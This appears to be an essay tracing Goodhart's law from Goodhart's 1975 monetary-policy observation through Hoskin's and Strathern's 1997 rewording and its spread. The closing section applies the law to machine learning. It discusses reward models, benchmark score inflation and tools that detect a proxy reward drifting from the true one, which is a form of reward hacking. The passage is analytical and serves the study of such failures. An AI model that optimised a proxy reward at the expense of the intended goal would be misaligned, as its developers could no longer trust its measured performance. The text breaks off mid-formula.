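# "When a measure becomes a target": Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase of Goodhart's law and how it spread

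## What Charles Goodhart said in 1975

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone uses it to control things. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who was advising the Bank of England on monetary policy when he put the idea into a 1975 conference paper about money. Most people who know the law know it from a sentence the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in a 1997 article about the auditing of universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is about what happens to a single number when people have to reach it, whereas Goodhart's is about a relationship between quantities.

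### Steering by the money supply

A central bank that wants to keep inflation down cannot control it directly. It can move short-term interest rates or restrict what banks do, but these actions affect prices much later, and the effect is mixed with that of everything else that has happened to the economy. In the 1970s central banks looked for a quantity that they could steer and that moved with the thing they cared about, which economists call an intermediate target. *Monetary Policy and the Economy* (Macfarlane and Stevens, 1989) explains that a central bank uses its instruments to pursue an intermediate objective because that objective is related to the final one. If that relationship breaks down, hitting the intermediate target no longer helps the bank achieve its final objective.

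The usual candidate was a monetary aggregate, a measure of the money in the economy. There are several, because it isn't obvious what to count as money. Narrow money, or M1, is roughly cash plus bank deposits people can spend on demand. Broad money, which in Britain meant M3, adds other deposits, including the large "wholesale" ones that banks bid for in the money markets.

Inflation made these counts of money attractive. Gordon Richardson, the Governor of the Bank of England, explained why in a lecture, *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978). An interest rate has two parts, the inflation that people expect and the real cost of borrowing, and nobody can observe expectations. At a rate of 13%, the real cost is 8% if borrowers expect prices to rise by 5%, but minus 2% if they expect 15%. British inflation became higher and more erratic after 1970, so the Bank could no longer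 judge from the level of interest rates whether its policy was tight or loose, and the quantity of money looked like a better guide.

The money supply was a better guide only if it moved with income, and in the late 1960s it seemed to. Goodhart (1997), in the memoir *Whither Now?*, recalls that when he joined the Bank in 1968, it had no other expert on recent monetary theory. The Bank asked him to find out whether the British demand for money was predictable. This meant estimating a demand-for-money function, an equation that predicts how much money people will hold given their incomes and interest rates. The results, which the Bank published in 1970, showed a fairly stable relationship for both M1 and M3.

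Other countries had similar equations and also had to choose an aggregate. In his entry *Goodhart's law* for the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking* (2015; second edition 2025), Goodhart wrote that each country tended to choose the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income in current prices, and hence with inflation. Britain fits this a bit loosely, because both of its aggregates had passed the test. In his memoir, Goodhart attributes the preference for M3 largely to bookkeeping, since the Bank could trace movements in M3 back to their sources in credit.

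### What broke

British banks had worked under direct limits on their lending more or less continuously since 1939. In September 1971 the authorities dropped the limits in a reform called *Competition and Credit Control*. The Bank used Goodhart's equation as one of its arguments for the change. If the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, interest rates alone could control the money supply.

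Over the next two years, M3 grew at about 26% a year and M1 at about 10%, according to the figures in Richardson's lecture. The historian Duncan Needham (2014) puts the rise in broad money at 72% by December 1973, when the authorities in effect abandoned the policy. Neither incomes nor interest rates could account for this growth. Goodhart writes in the memoir that his function "broke down within a couple of years of being estimated". In the lecture slides *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (2011), Needham calls the Bank's equations "spectacularly wrong in 1972".

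This happened mostly because banks, once free to compete, bid so hard for wholesale deposits that a well-placed firm could arguably borrow from a bank and redeposit the money at a profit. If a firm did this with £1 million, M3 rose by £1 million even though nobody had bought anything. Business that the old controls had driven out of the banks also returned, which again raised M3 by more than it raised spending. M1 excluded most of these deposits, and its equation held up.

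Then Goodhart noticed that it wasn't only Britain. Between 1972 and 1974 money-demand equations went wrong in most developed countries, and almost always the worst failure was in the aggregate that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He grants in the encyclopedia entry that some deterioration was to be expected in years that contained an oil shock, a property boom and bust, and wild interest rates. It was the pattern that struck him. (Picking the best performer out of several past records would also lead to some disappointment, since part of any winning record is luck. But luck running out should drop the favourite back among the others, and Goodhart was seeing it fall below them.)

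Goodhart calls this evidence limited. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, summarises a later study by Andersen that gives it some support. The study found that, across a range of developed economies, the targeted aggregate behaved differently from the others, which is a weaker finding than that it behaved worst.

According to Goodhart's entry, central banks adopted monetary targets in the early 1970s and the relationships had broken down by 1975. But the first published target was West Germany's in late 1974, as Hotson (2010) records in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*. The United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975, and Britain only in July 1976, a year after Goodhart had spoken. So the early failures can't have been failures of published targets. In Britain, the Bank and the Treasury had followed unpublished money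 supply objectives since 1971, as Needham shows in *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73*.

In the case the law originally described, the banks that broke the M3 relationship were competing for market share. Nobody had told them to reach a figure for M3 or paid them for reaching one, and the official objective was unpublished. The steering of M3 was only part of the trouble. Goodhart puts much of the blame on the reform itself, whereas critics at the time blamed lax policy. The Bank had relied on a regularity to justify a new system of control, and the new system changed the behaviour that had produced the regularity.

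### The sentence and its parts

In July 1975, Goodhart, James Tobin and Richard Cooper were the overseas visitors at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference on monetary economics in Sydney. Goodhart contributed two papers to the published volumes. According to the Bank's *Select Bibliography of Published Research*, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" contains the first reference to the law. The paper discusses the new British approach of 1971, which had proved "troublesome and at times unhappy", according to the abstract of the 1984 reprint. Goodhart proposed in the paper that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it to control something.

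A regularity here is a stable, non-coincidental relationship between two or more quantities in past data. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns genuine relationships that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Steele's example is wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. A government that wants fewer births might therefore restrict the sale of rings, but people could still marry without them and have children without marrying.

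The government in that story attempts control by moving one quantity in the hope of moving the other. A jeweller who counts rings to forecast weddings puts no pressure on anything, and neither does an economist who only watches M3. In a passage that Steele quotes, Goodhart expects trouble because past relationships depended on the policy aims of the time, so nothing guarantees that they will continue under a different policy. Goodhart's 1975 sentence doesn't use the words "measure" or "target", and it doesn't require anyone to be under orders to produce a number.

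With "tend to", Goodhart conceded that some regularities will survive. The Reserve Bank of Australia's 1986 paper suggests why. A small change in policy may not be worth the trouble of adapting to, although a run of small changes can add up. A long-standing fixed rule, such as the gold standard, is also unlikely to produce a sudden shift in behaviour, because people have already adapted to it. Goodhart himself dropped the qualification in 1997, when he restated the law to say that if a government relies on a regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse".

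In an invented example, an economy has an income of 100 a year and 50 of counted money, and the ratio of income to money has been 2 since records began. The authorities want income to stay at 100, so they hold counted money at 50. To keep doing business, borrowers and lenders turn to instruments that the statisticians don't count, and income rises to 120. The ratio is now 2.4. An official who still multiplies counted money by 2 will estimate income at 100, which is 20 too low. The count of money is as accurate as before, but it no longer predicts income.

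The opposite happened in Britain in 1972 and 1973, when business moved into the measured money supply and money grew faster than income. The later 1970s look more like the invented case. At the end of 1973 the Bank had introduced a scheme, nicknamed the "corset", to restrain the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits. When the corset was reintroduced in 1976, Goodhart recalls, the banks were better prepared and moved business off their books. That business returned after the corset was removed in the summer of 1980. Goodhart and his colleagues forecast that M3 would rise by a little over 2% in a month, but it rose by nearly 5%, with no comparable surge in incomes afterwards. By this time the Thatcher government had made M3 the published centrepiece of its economic strategy, against the Bank's advice that the link with income was too unreliable for that purpose.

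Other countries had much the same experience with their published targets. Argy, Brennan and Stevens (1990), in *Monetary Targeting*, looked at nine industrial countries and found that most had switched to a different aggregate and two had given up targets entirely. "We didn't abandon monetary targets, they abandoned us", the Canadian central banker Gerald Bouey said, in the version that Grenville (1997) quotes in *The Evolution of Monetary Policy*. (Goodhart's memoir credits the quip to Bouey's successor, John Crow.)

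Hotson, who worked in Goodhart's part of the Bank, would exclude the British targets of 1976 and after from this story because he insists they never rested on a stable equation. Colleagues who looked for one for M3 reported in 1977 that they could find nothing simple that worked, and Hotson thinks the real purpose of the targets was to restrain government spending. If he is right, no regularity was left to collapse by then, and the earlier episode, when the Bank had an equation and acted on it, is better British evidence for Goodhart's law.

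### A "jocular footnote"

Goodhart has consistently played down the importance of the line. In the memoir he calls it a "jocular footnote" and finds it slightly odd that his public reputation rests on it. In the encyclopedia entry he calls it a "semi-jocular statement" that he never expected people to use regularly, let alone seriously. *Big data*, an article from the think tank Radix UK, reports his remark that he was better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

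Goodhart considers the "Lucas critique", published by the American economist Robert Lucas in 1976, the serious version of his own law. Lucas argued that the relationships in past economic data reflect how people behaved under the policies then in force. When the policy changes, people change their behaviour, so economists can't use the old relationships to predict what the new policy will do.

Goodhart writes in the entry that his law contains the core of this, but that it rested on no deeper analysis, only "some limited empirical observation". He also thinks his law is broader, because authorities who have set a target want to be seen to meet it, and so may alter their own conduct or ignore manipulation by the people they regulate. This is much closer to the popular wording than anything in the events of 1972 and 1973. Steele adds that Lucas, unlike Goodhart, offered economists a solution,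 which is to build their models on relationships that already allow for how rational people will respond to a change of policy.

Others had reworded the law well before Strathern did. The 99th edition of *Pears Cyclopaedia* (1990–1), a British general reference book, included a version in which a government's attempt to regulate a particular set of financial assets makes them unreliable as indicators of economic trends, because financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets". The Cambridge scientist Michael McIntyre (2000) later reproduced this wording on a web page about the law. It keeps Goodhart's banking setting and mechanism, but now describes the failure as one of the indicator.

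## How Hoskin and Strathern reworded the law

Strathern took the idea of a measure becoming a target from "The 'awful idea of accountability'", a 1996 book chapter by Keith Hoskin, a British scholar of accounting and education. The title uses a phrase from around 1800, when "awful" could still mean awe-inspiring. Hoskin states Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". He writes that people are ruefully coming to recognise this as one of the overriding laws of the age, so he evidently thought the idea was already in circulation.

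Goodhart offered his law as a rule of thumb after watching some equations fail. Hoskin wanted to explain why it seemed inescapable. He calls it "the inevitable corollary" of accountability, which he considers a modern invention and distinguishes from responsibility. A shepherd can be responsible for a flock, and answer for any missing sheep, without having a figure to reach. Accountability in Hoskin's sense involves comparing people's measured performance with plans and forecasts, so a number that records what they did also becomes a number they ought to reach. The chapter's subtitle, "inscribing people into the measurement of objects", refers to this extension of measurement from things to people.

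If Hoskin is right, accountability consists of turning measures into targets, so a manager who does this isn't misusing the measure. But it doesn't follow that every target is a bad measure. Suppose a swimming teacher tells a class that everyone must be able to swim 25 metres by July, and the whole class practises and passes. The test still shows who can swim 25 metres, which is all the teacher wanted to know.

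### A lecture at Girton College

Strathern was professor of social anthropology at Cambridge when she gave a lecture at Girton College on 11 March 1997. *European Review* published the lecture that July as *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which contains her famous paraphrase of Goodhart's law.

Its subject is the inspection of universities. British governments used to interfere little in how universities were run. An essay in the London Review of Books compares the old ministry, which gave the University Grants Committee a large sum and trusted it to spend the money well, to an eighteenth-century patron. By 1997 two national exercises had replaced much of that trust.

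The older one was the Research Assessment Exercise, or RAE, which began in 1986. Panels of academics rated each department's research, and the ratings affected how much money its university received. The Grants Committee had been paying universities on the assumption that academics spent a third of their time on research, and the first exercises were partly a check on whether they did. The Teaching Quality Assessment, or TQA, followed in 1993. Assessors judged each department's teaching separately, and departments prepared by filling boxes with course books, lecture summaries and marked scripts.

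In Strathern's account, both the TQA and the RAE examined the institution. The TQA assessed how a department organised its teaching, not how much its students knew. The RAE rated the research itself, but it also gave credit for a good "research culture", on the theory that such a culture produces good research. Strathern compares this credit to giving candidates marks "for bringing their pencils into the exam".

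She calls the habits and expectations that grew up around this checking the "audit culture". Her main charge against audit is that "it has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". She doesn't reject the values behind it, and she grants in the article's abstract that accountability is important. But an inspection gives people new work, which takes time from the work being inspected.

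Michael Power, an accounting professor whose 1994 pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* Strathern cites, offers an example in an article for *The Times Higher Education Supplement*. He had read that his colleague, the historian Paul Preston, would spend the summer of 1996 going through RAE documents instead of doing research. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), an article for the higher education think tank HEPI, provides broader evidence from 52 interviews in 18 British business schools. It finds that academics and their managers respond strategically to performance metrics, in ways that may look rational for the institution but can harm academic work and staff wellbeing. Interviews are good evidence that people change what they do, though they can't show how much teaching or research is lost. The article still supports holding universities accountable and accepts that metrics have their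 uses.

### How Cambridge began to give marks

Strathern argues that universities helped to invent audit and were not simply its victims. She goes back to the examinations of eighteenth-century Cambridge to support this, drawing on Hoskin among others.

In her account, Cambridge developed written and oral examinations from the middle of the century. The results were meant to show how well students had learned their material, and they also reflected on their teachers. To compare students, examiners needed more than a general impression. In 1792 somebody proposed giving every answer a numerical mark, so that examiners could declare the best candidate "Number One". This combined examining with numbers and writing, and anyone could inspect the written results later. Strathern calls the outcome "a new morality of attainment". Once people could measure a performance, they could also set a level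 for the next one to reach.

The dates are somewhat uncertain. Starkey (2016), in *Thoughts on exams*, a Cambridge web page reporting a talk on the university's history, dates the first written examination paper to 1800 and describes everything before it as oral, which would make written examinations in the mid-eighteenth century unlikely. The two accounts may describe different things, since students could have written down answers to spoken questions before anybody produced a question paper. Either way, Cambridge was using or discussing both marks and written papers by about 1800, which is enough for Strathern's argument.

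It is easier to confirm that the method spread. The examination was the Senate House Examination, which became the Mathematical Tripos in 1824. Rayner (1988) writes in *Presidential Address 1988* that it was the model for public examinations in schools.

Strathern saw the RAE as an old Cambridge technique coming back to the university ("1792 all over again!"). The first examiners had used students' marks to judge students and, indirectly, their teachers. The RAE panels likewise conflated the quality of a piece of research with that of the department it came from.

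### The paragraph on page 308

The sentence appears on the fourth page of a seventeen-page article, in the part about the history of examinations. Strathern states it without quotation marks: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She follows it immediately with the example of British degree results. The more people come to expect a 2.1, she writes, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances", meaning that it becomes less useful for telling better performers from worse ones.

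Strathern then writes, "Hoskin describes this as 'Goodhart's law'". She traces the name to Goodhart's observation that instruments of monetary control lead people to invent other devices to regain flexibility. Her "this" could refer to the general sentence or to the remark about degrees, but Hoskin's own wording matches the general sentence.

Strathern goes on to call measurable targets "enticing tools for improvement". If getting better means getting a higher number on a shared scale, anyone can apply the idea to almost anything. She reports Hoskin's view that accountability came from written, numerical assessment together with a merging of "is" and "ought". For example, an average mark of 62 records how last year's students did, but if the department tells this year's students that it expects 62, the same number becomes a standard they ought to meet. Strathern is concerned with how natural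 that step feels, and the failure of the measure is only one of its consequences.

The sentence is therefore Strathern's wording of a rule she found in Hoskin, and both credit the rule to Goodhart. Hoskin supplied the idea of a measure that becomes a target. Strathern changed Hoskin's "every measure which" to "when a measure", which is easier to read and just as general. Neither version keeps Goodhart's "tend to". More important, she changed "becomes a bad measure" to "ceases to be a good measure", which is a weaker claim. A measure can stop being good because it no longer separates people, without misleading anyone about what they have achieved, as in her example.

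Goodhart wrote neither sentence. What Strathern attributes to him directly is the point about new devices, which is a fair short description of British banks moving business off their books under the corset. It leaves out the statistical regularity, and it is closer to the version in *Pears Cyclopaedia* than to the one from Sydney. Her list of fifteen references includes Hoskin's chapter "and references therein" but nothing by Goodhart, so she probably knew the law at second hand. (Michael McIntyre's University of Cambridge web page gives the same line of descent, crediting the restatement to Strathern "following Hoskin".)

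### When nearly everyone has a 2.1

British universities sort honours degrees into classes, which from highest to lowest are a first, an upper second (2.1), a lower second (2.2) and a third. Employers and postgraduate courses often ask for "a 2.1 or better", so many students worry about the line between a 2.1 and a 2.2.

If 40 of 100 graduates have a 2.1 or better, an employer who interviews only those 40 has cut the field by more than half. If 90 have a 2.1 or better, the same rule removes only ten people and doesn't help the employer choose among the other 90. This can happen even if nobody cheats and the examiners mark every script correctly.

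One measure of the loss is how often the grade separates two graduates picked at random. If k graduates out of n have the grade, there are k × (n − k) pairs in which one has it and the other doesn't, out of n × (n − 1) / 2 possible pairs. With 40 holders in 100, that is 2,400 pairs out of 4,950, or 48%. With 90 holders, it is 900 pairs, or 18%.

The formula also shows a limit to Strathern's claim. The grade separates the most pairs when half the graduates have it, so by this test it becomes a better discriminator as the number of holders rises from 10 to 50, and gets worse only after that. An employer who wants the very best few might still prefer the grade when only 10 have it. Lacking a 2.1 is more informative when 90 have the grade than when 40 do, because it places a graduate in the bottom ten rather than the bottom 60.

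Real cases much like this occurred in the year of Strathern's lecture. Oxford University Gazette's *Final Honour Schools 1997* lists 26 candidates in Archaeology and Anthropology, the course closest to her own subject. Seven got firsts, 18 got 2.1s and one got a 2.2. "A 2.1 or better" separated only 25 of the 325 possible pairs of candidates, or about 8%, while getting a first separated 41%. In Ancient and Modern History, where 10 of the 15 candidates got a 2.1 and nobody got a first, the 2.1 line still separated 48% of pairs. These are small groups at a university that selects its students carefully, and a single year's results can't show whether the grade had become less useful over time.

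The example also doesn't show why so many graduates have the grade. They may have learned more, or examiners may have become more generous. The New Statesman (2019) argued for the second explanation in a polemic about British degrees, calling the apparent improvement "a mirage". It quotes the Swansea linguist Robert Penhallurick, who complained to a parliamentary inquiry that reported in 2009 of "a lack of courage" in defending academic standards. Such testimony is useful, but it comes from people who were already worried, and it can't establish how much of the rise is due to lenient marking.

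A university can also change its results by changing how it calculates degree classes. The higher education website Wonkhe compared the published rules of more than 150 British universities and found fundamentally different methods, so two students with identical marks can get different classes at different universities.

In Strathern's example, a "good measure" is one that tells people apart. A grade that 90% of graduates hold does little to help an employer choose between them, whichever of these explanations is right. The explanation does matter to someone who wants to know what graduates have learned, because if they really are better, a 2.1 measures their knowledge as well as it ever did.

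The example doesn't strictly need a target. If universities simply admitted abler students, the share with a 2.1 could rise to 90% without anybody aiming for it, and the grade would still become less useful for telling students apart. For the expectation itself to do the damage, as Strathern claims, students would also have to work towards the 2.1, or examiners feel obliged to award it, because everyone expects it. That is plausible, but she gives no evidence for it in the paragraph. Later quotation has sometimes blurred the example. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, a blog post that quotes the article at length, drops "2.1" from the sentence. This leaves a remark about "examination performance" in general, without the threshold that made the crowding easy to see.

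Governments that rank whole institutions have the same problem as the employer. Dixon and Hood (2016) say in *Ranking Academic Research Performance* that, to improve performance, a system like Britain's research rankings must distinguish meaningfully between institutions and keep its basis of assessment stable enough to show change over time. These requirements can conflict. If most departments reach the top grade, the assessors can add a higher one, but that makes the new results harder to compare with the old.

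### Performing to the targets

Seventeen days after the Girton lecture, *The Times Higher Education Supplement* printed Strathern's letter *Missing the target* (1997). She was replying to Nelson and colleagues, who had proposed a set of "useful indicators" to help the public follow the progress of research and teaching. Strathern called their remarks "naive in the extreme" and said they had failed to see that "such procedures themselves generate activities". She argued that universities would devote substantial resources to performing well on the indicators, and administrators would do work that was neither teaching nor research. She could see no connection between better information about management targets and better decisions about teaching or research.

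This complaint differs from the one about the 2.1, where the grade stops distinguishing between students even though nobody has wasted any effort. In the letter, the indicators could be perfectly accurate and still do harm, because of the resources universities put into them. *'Improving ratings'* mainly argues that audit endangers what it audits, and the letter is closer to that argument than the article's most famous sentence is.

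Strathern continued this argument in *Audit Cultures*, a collection of essays she edited in 2000. The Fondazione Bassetti (2005), an Italian foundation concerned with responsibility in innovation, describes the book as an attempt to chart a new "kind of culture on the make". The practices it covers began in financial accounting and had spread beyond any single kind of institution. Their moral vocabulary of "good practice" makes them hard to oppose. Strathern later observed, similarly, that people can hardly say they don't want to be useful, any more than they can refuse to be held accountable for their actions.

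In the same year as the book, Strathern extended the argument in an essay, "The Tyranny of Transparency", where she doubts that making an institution's workings visible is ever a neutral act. This fits her earlier account of the TQA, in which assessors saw a great deal of how departments organised their teaching and much less of what students had learned.

Two decades after the Girton lecture, Strathern (2017) commented on a set of essays about academic indicators by scholars who study science and technology. By then she was interested in how much room academics have to negotiate with the systems that assess them, and which parts of those systems are "open for play". She also noted that the editors had quoted many authors from their own field, and suggested that a reader could take this as "another index of growth".

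## How the new sentence displaced the old one

### A radio programme and two web pages

Michael McIntyre, who thought auditing had got out of hand, put up two web pages about Goodhart's law in 2000 and revised them over the next two years. On one, he set out three wordings of the law: the one from *Pears Cyclopaedia*, Goodhart's own and Strathern's. He wrote that Strathern had restated the law "more succinctly and more generally".

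The other page accompanied a transcript of the BBC radio programme *Analysis* about the spread of rules and targets in Britain. In *Audit, Education, and Goodhart's Law*, McIntyre thanks Strathern for "some socioanthropological perspectives", which suggests the two had been in touch. He adds that the programme contained the most succinct statement of Goodhart's law he had seen, "What's counted counts", and ranks Strathern's sentence second.

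Yet nobody in the programme mentions Goodhart or his law. In the BBC's *Rough Counting*, broadcast on 4 November 1999, the line is spoken by Peter Miller, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, who calls it one of his favourite phrases. Miller explains that people become fixed on whatever they start to count, and that universities worry about whether they will get a four or a five for their research. McIntyre called this Goodhart's law, but it fits the law only loosely, because universities could care a great deal about a research grade that was perfectly accurate.

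The economist John Kay came closer to the law in the same programme, also without naming it. In the 1980s, he said, banks began to set their managers lending targets, which were easy to meet "if you weren't too concerned about getting the money back". The amount a manager lent was then a poor guide to how good the lending was.

McIntyre also complained that the new quality-assurance bodies never seemed to mention Goodhart's law. He based this only on a quick web search, but it doesn't fit well with Hoskin's remark, four years earlier, that people were coming to recognise the law. McIntyre himself was already applying it well outside economics, for example to patent examiners who judged their own work by how many patents they approved, whether or not the patents made sense.

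### Wikipedia and Goodhart

Strathern's sentence competed with a longer wording of the law, which said that a social or economic measure that becomes a target for policy loses the "information content" that qualified it for the role. *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, an early post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, used this wording and cited Wikipedia as its source. Kay (2012) gave a similar wording in *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation*, and by then he was using Goodhart's name.

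This wording falls between the old sentence and the new one. It mentions a measure and a target, but it also raises the question of what the measure used to indicate. Kay's answer is the thing policy-makers want to influence, whose relationship to the target changes when people change their behaviour to meet the target. For a bank, the target might be "value at risk", an estimate of how much it could lose, and the objective is to limit the risks it really runs. Kay thought this probably explained why Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, had found that more complex rules were worse.

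Wikipedia's article on the law now opens with Strathern's sentence, and Goodhart's own comes after it.

Goodhart relied on Wikipedia too. In his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, he writes that Hoskin has illustrated the law's broader applicability, "as noted in Wikipedia". He seems to have learned of Hoskin, Strathern's source, from Wikipedia. He then refers readers to Strathern, who "restated the same concept", and quotes her sentence without objection.

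The entry made it easier to treat the two sentences as interchangeable, since nobody had a better claim to object than Goodhart. But he gives the matter only one sentence and doesn't argue the point. He also seems to have kept his own wording. Santander's conference biography, *Charles Goodhart*, which is late enough to mention his retirement from Morgan Stanley at 80, still gives the law as a claim about statistical regularities.

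### Who gets the credit

Business audiences were hearing the paraphrase by 2005. That October, in *The perverse and the reverse*, a lecture on commerce at Gresham College in London, Mainelli gave the same three wordings as McIntyre, in the same order, and credited the last to Strathern. He didn't say where he had found them. He also presented the *Pears* wording as Goodhart's original and the 1975 sentence as a later version that Goodhart preferred, although the *Pears* edition that McIntyre cites came out fifteen years after the Sydney conference.

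Mainelli added that a measure becomes a target when somebody attaches an incentive to it, which Strathern's sentence leaves out. His main example is a fund manager whose results investors compare with a benchmark, such as a share index. The comparison is informative until investors start moving their money to whoever beats the benchmark. A manager can then replace a one-year government bond with a one-year company bond that pays one percentage point more. Companies rarely default, so in most years the manager beats the benchmark by taking a risk that the comparison doesn't show. If the company does default, the manager closes the fund, and investors who look only at surviving funds never see the failure. Mainelli gives no figures for how common this is. The example fits both wordings, because a past link between beating the benchmark and investing well has broken down.

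Some research on public services credits the paraphrase very carefully. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska quote Goodhart first and then attribute the paraphrase to Strathern, "following Hoskin", with the page number. But they misquote Goodhart as claiming that a regularity "will start to collapse". He wrote "will tend to collapse", so the misquotation drops his qualification.

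Their study covers British government spending from the early 1990s to the mid-2010s and draws on more than 100 interviews. They find that officials made the figures look better by moving items between categories. For example, a ministry might spend £100 million on training and £20 million on travel to training courses. If the government promised to protect training, the ministry could start counting the travel as training. The reported figure would rise by 20% although nobody had received any more training, and it would no longer be comparable with earlier years' figures.

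Hood and Piotrowska point out that the word "gaming" wasn't in Goodhart's formulation and gained currency only in the early 2000s. In a favourite story about gaming, a Soviet factory meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. Hood and Piotrowska trace the story to a "famous if perhaps apocryphal" 1950s cartoon in the magazine *Krokodil*. The LessWrong post describes Soviet nail factories as the most famous examples of Goodhart's law. The cartoon is some twenty years older than the law, and nobody in the story is relying on a statistical relationship, but the story fits Strathern's sentence very well. The new wording let people cite many older stories as examples of Goodhart's law.

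A Times Higher Education column by a lecturer who hates exams credits Goodhart with suggesting that "when the measure becomes a target it ceases to be a useful measure", though he didn't write those words. The column is about students chasing final grades, which is almost exactly Strathern's example, but it doesn't mention her.

The glossary of FORRT, an open-scholarship project, does credit her, again with the page number, and applies the law to the metrics that institutions use to judge research. But its entry, *Goodhart's law*, defines the law as the observation that measuring something "inherently changes user behaviour", which is neither Goodhart's claim nor Strathern's. In an article on energy-efficiency standards, the journalist Ed Crooks quotes Goodhart's sentence correctly, but then gives as the "general principle" that any measure used as a target for policy becomes unreliable,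 and credits that to nobody. These examples are too few to show which habit is most common.

### Why people preferred it

Why Strathern's sentence displaced Goodhart's is a matter of interpretation. Brevity is a weak explanation, since her sentence has 13 words and his has 17. Miller's "What is counted, counts" is shorter than both, but it isn't the one people quote.

The vocabulary probably mattered more. Readers need some background to understand "statistical regularity" and "control purposes" in Goodhart's sentence, while the hardest words in Strathern's are "measure" and "target". Unintended Consequences, a blog that quoted her article at length, says that people reinterpret Goodhart's original "so that we can talk about more than economics". Dan Davies argues in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that Strathern's sentence can't be right, but even he grants that it is "catchy".

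Goodhart thinks his law caught on, mainly in British social science, because its presentation "seemed simpler" than that of the Lucas critique. If he is right, an even simpler version could have displaced his wording for the same reason.

Strathern's sentence is also easier to apply. Goodhart's requires two quantities, past data that connect them and somebody who relied on the connection, while Strathern's requires only a score and people trying to raise it. Schools, hospitals, call centres and every machine-learning system have both.

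### Machine learning

Thomas and Uminsky (2020) built an argument on this in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. To train a deep-learning model, engineers choose a cost function, a formula that measures performance by turning the model's errors into a single number. Training then adjusts the model's internal settings with the sole aim of making that number smaller. They conclude that deep learning is by definition "a process in which a measure is the target", and that AI probably makes the usual dangers of chasing a metric worse.

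The definition makes a cost function a target, but it doesn't establish the other half of Strathern's sentence, that the measure stops being a good one. A cost function is a target from the first day of training, so there was no earlier period when it was a good measure. The harm depends on how far the cost differs from what the engineers want.

One of Thomas and Uminsky's examples shows the difficulty. Researchers looked in medical records for the best predictors of a future stroke, and several of the strongest, such as accidental injuries and colonoscopies, made no medical sense. The records showed only the strokes that doctors had diagnosed and coded, so the predictors largely identified people who use health care a lot. The measure was poor to begin with, and nobody had distorted it by aiming at it. Waiting times in English emergency departments are a better fit, because hospitals were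 under heavy pressure to see patients within four hours. According to official figures, they did so for 90% of patients, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen that fast.

Thomas and Uminsky credit the paraphrase to "Goodhart 2015 and Strathern 1997". The first is the encyclopedia entry in which Goodhart briefly approved of the sentence, which they treat as a source for it. They also retell the events of the 1970s in the paraphrase's terms, describing monetary "metrics" that broke down once central banks adopted them as targets.

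In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) printed Strathern's sentence as a quotation signed "Charles Goodhart". Their references include the 1984 reprint of Goodhart's Sydney paper, which doesn't contain the sentence, but nothing by Strathern. The paper is about reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score a chatbot's answers during its training. Near the end, they use the law to warn against pushing a reward model's score too high.

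Liu and colleagues' experiments show that it helps to start with a good measure, not that a good measure goes bad when it becomes a target. They tested how often various reward models scored the better of two answers higher. On the mixed test set, Starling-7B did so 78% of the time and Beaver-7B 46%, which is worse than chance. The chatbot they trained with Starling performed best, and the one they trained with Beaver performed worst.

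By 2026 AI researchers were using both ideas, often without distinguishing them. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026), a paper on training language models, includes a sample answer that presents Strathern's sentence as what Goodhart's law "states" and credits no author. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) uses the name as a verb and says metrics will be "Goodharted" if people treat them as targets without safeguards. It credits Goodhart's 1975 paper and a later classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

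*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes the older idea in what is apparently one of the synthetic documents its researchers use to train models. The document describes Goodhart's discovery as one about statistical regularities and even keeps Goodhart's phrase "tend to". But its example is unemployment and inflation, whereas Goodhart was writing about money.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Landgrebe and Smith distinguish the two wordings, crediting Goodhart with the observation about regularities in monetary policy and Strathern with generalising it into "its familiar form". They apply both to benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models. They argue that a benchmark is valid only as long as its scores correlate with the ability it was designed to detect, and that this correlation weakens once developers work to raise the scores.

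Their evidence from Chatbot Arena fits this better than their evidence from SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results after it audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, but those flaws existed before anyone treated the score as a target. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and each score includes some random error, the highest score will on average be about one and a half standard deviations too high.

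Landgrebe and Smith use this to defend their view that human-level general AI is mathematically impossible. Goodhart's law gives it little support, because a score that no longer tracks an ability can't show that the ability is missing.

Another paper from the same month, *Better Call Reward* (2026), uses the new verb but measures something very like Goodhart's regularity. It concerns models for legal reasoning, which train on a proxy reward that stands in for the true one. One of its tools takes the most recent stretch of training and calculates the correlation between the two rewards. A value near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards 0 or below means that the signal is "Goodharted". (The correlation could also fall for an innocent reason. If both rewards have levelled off, the remaining ups and downs may be mostly noise.)

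A second tool covers some of that gap. During the first tenth of training, when the two rewards are assumed to move in step, the researchers estimate how much the proxy normally rises for each unit of true reward, and call this α. From then on they calculate:

gap = (rise in proxy reward) − α × (rise in true reward)

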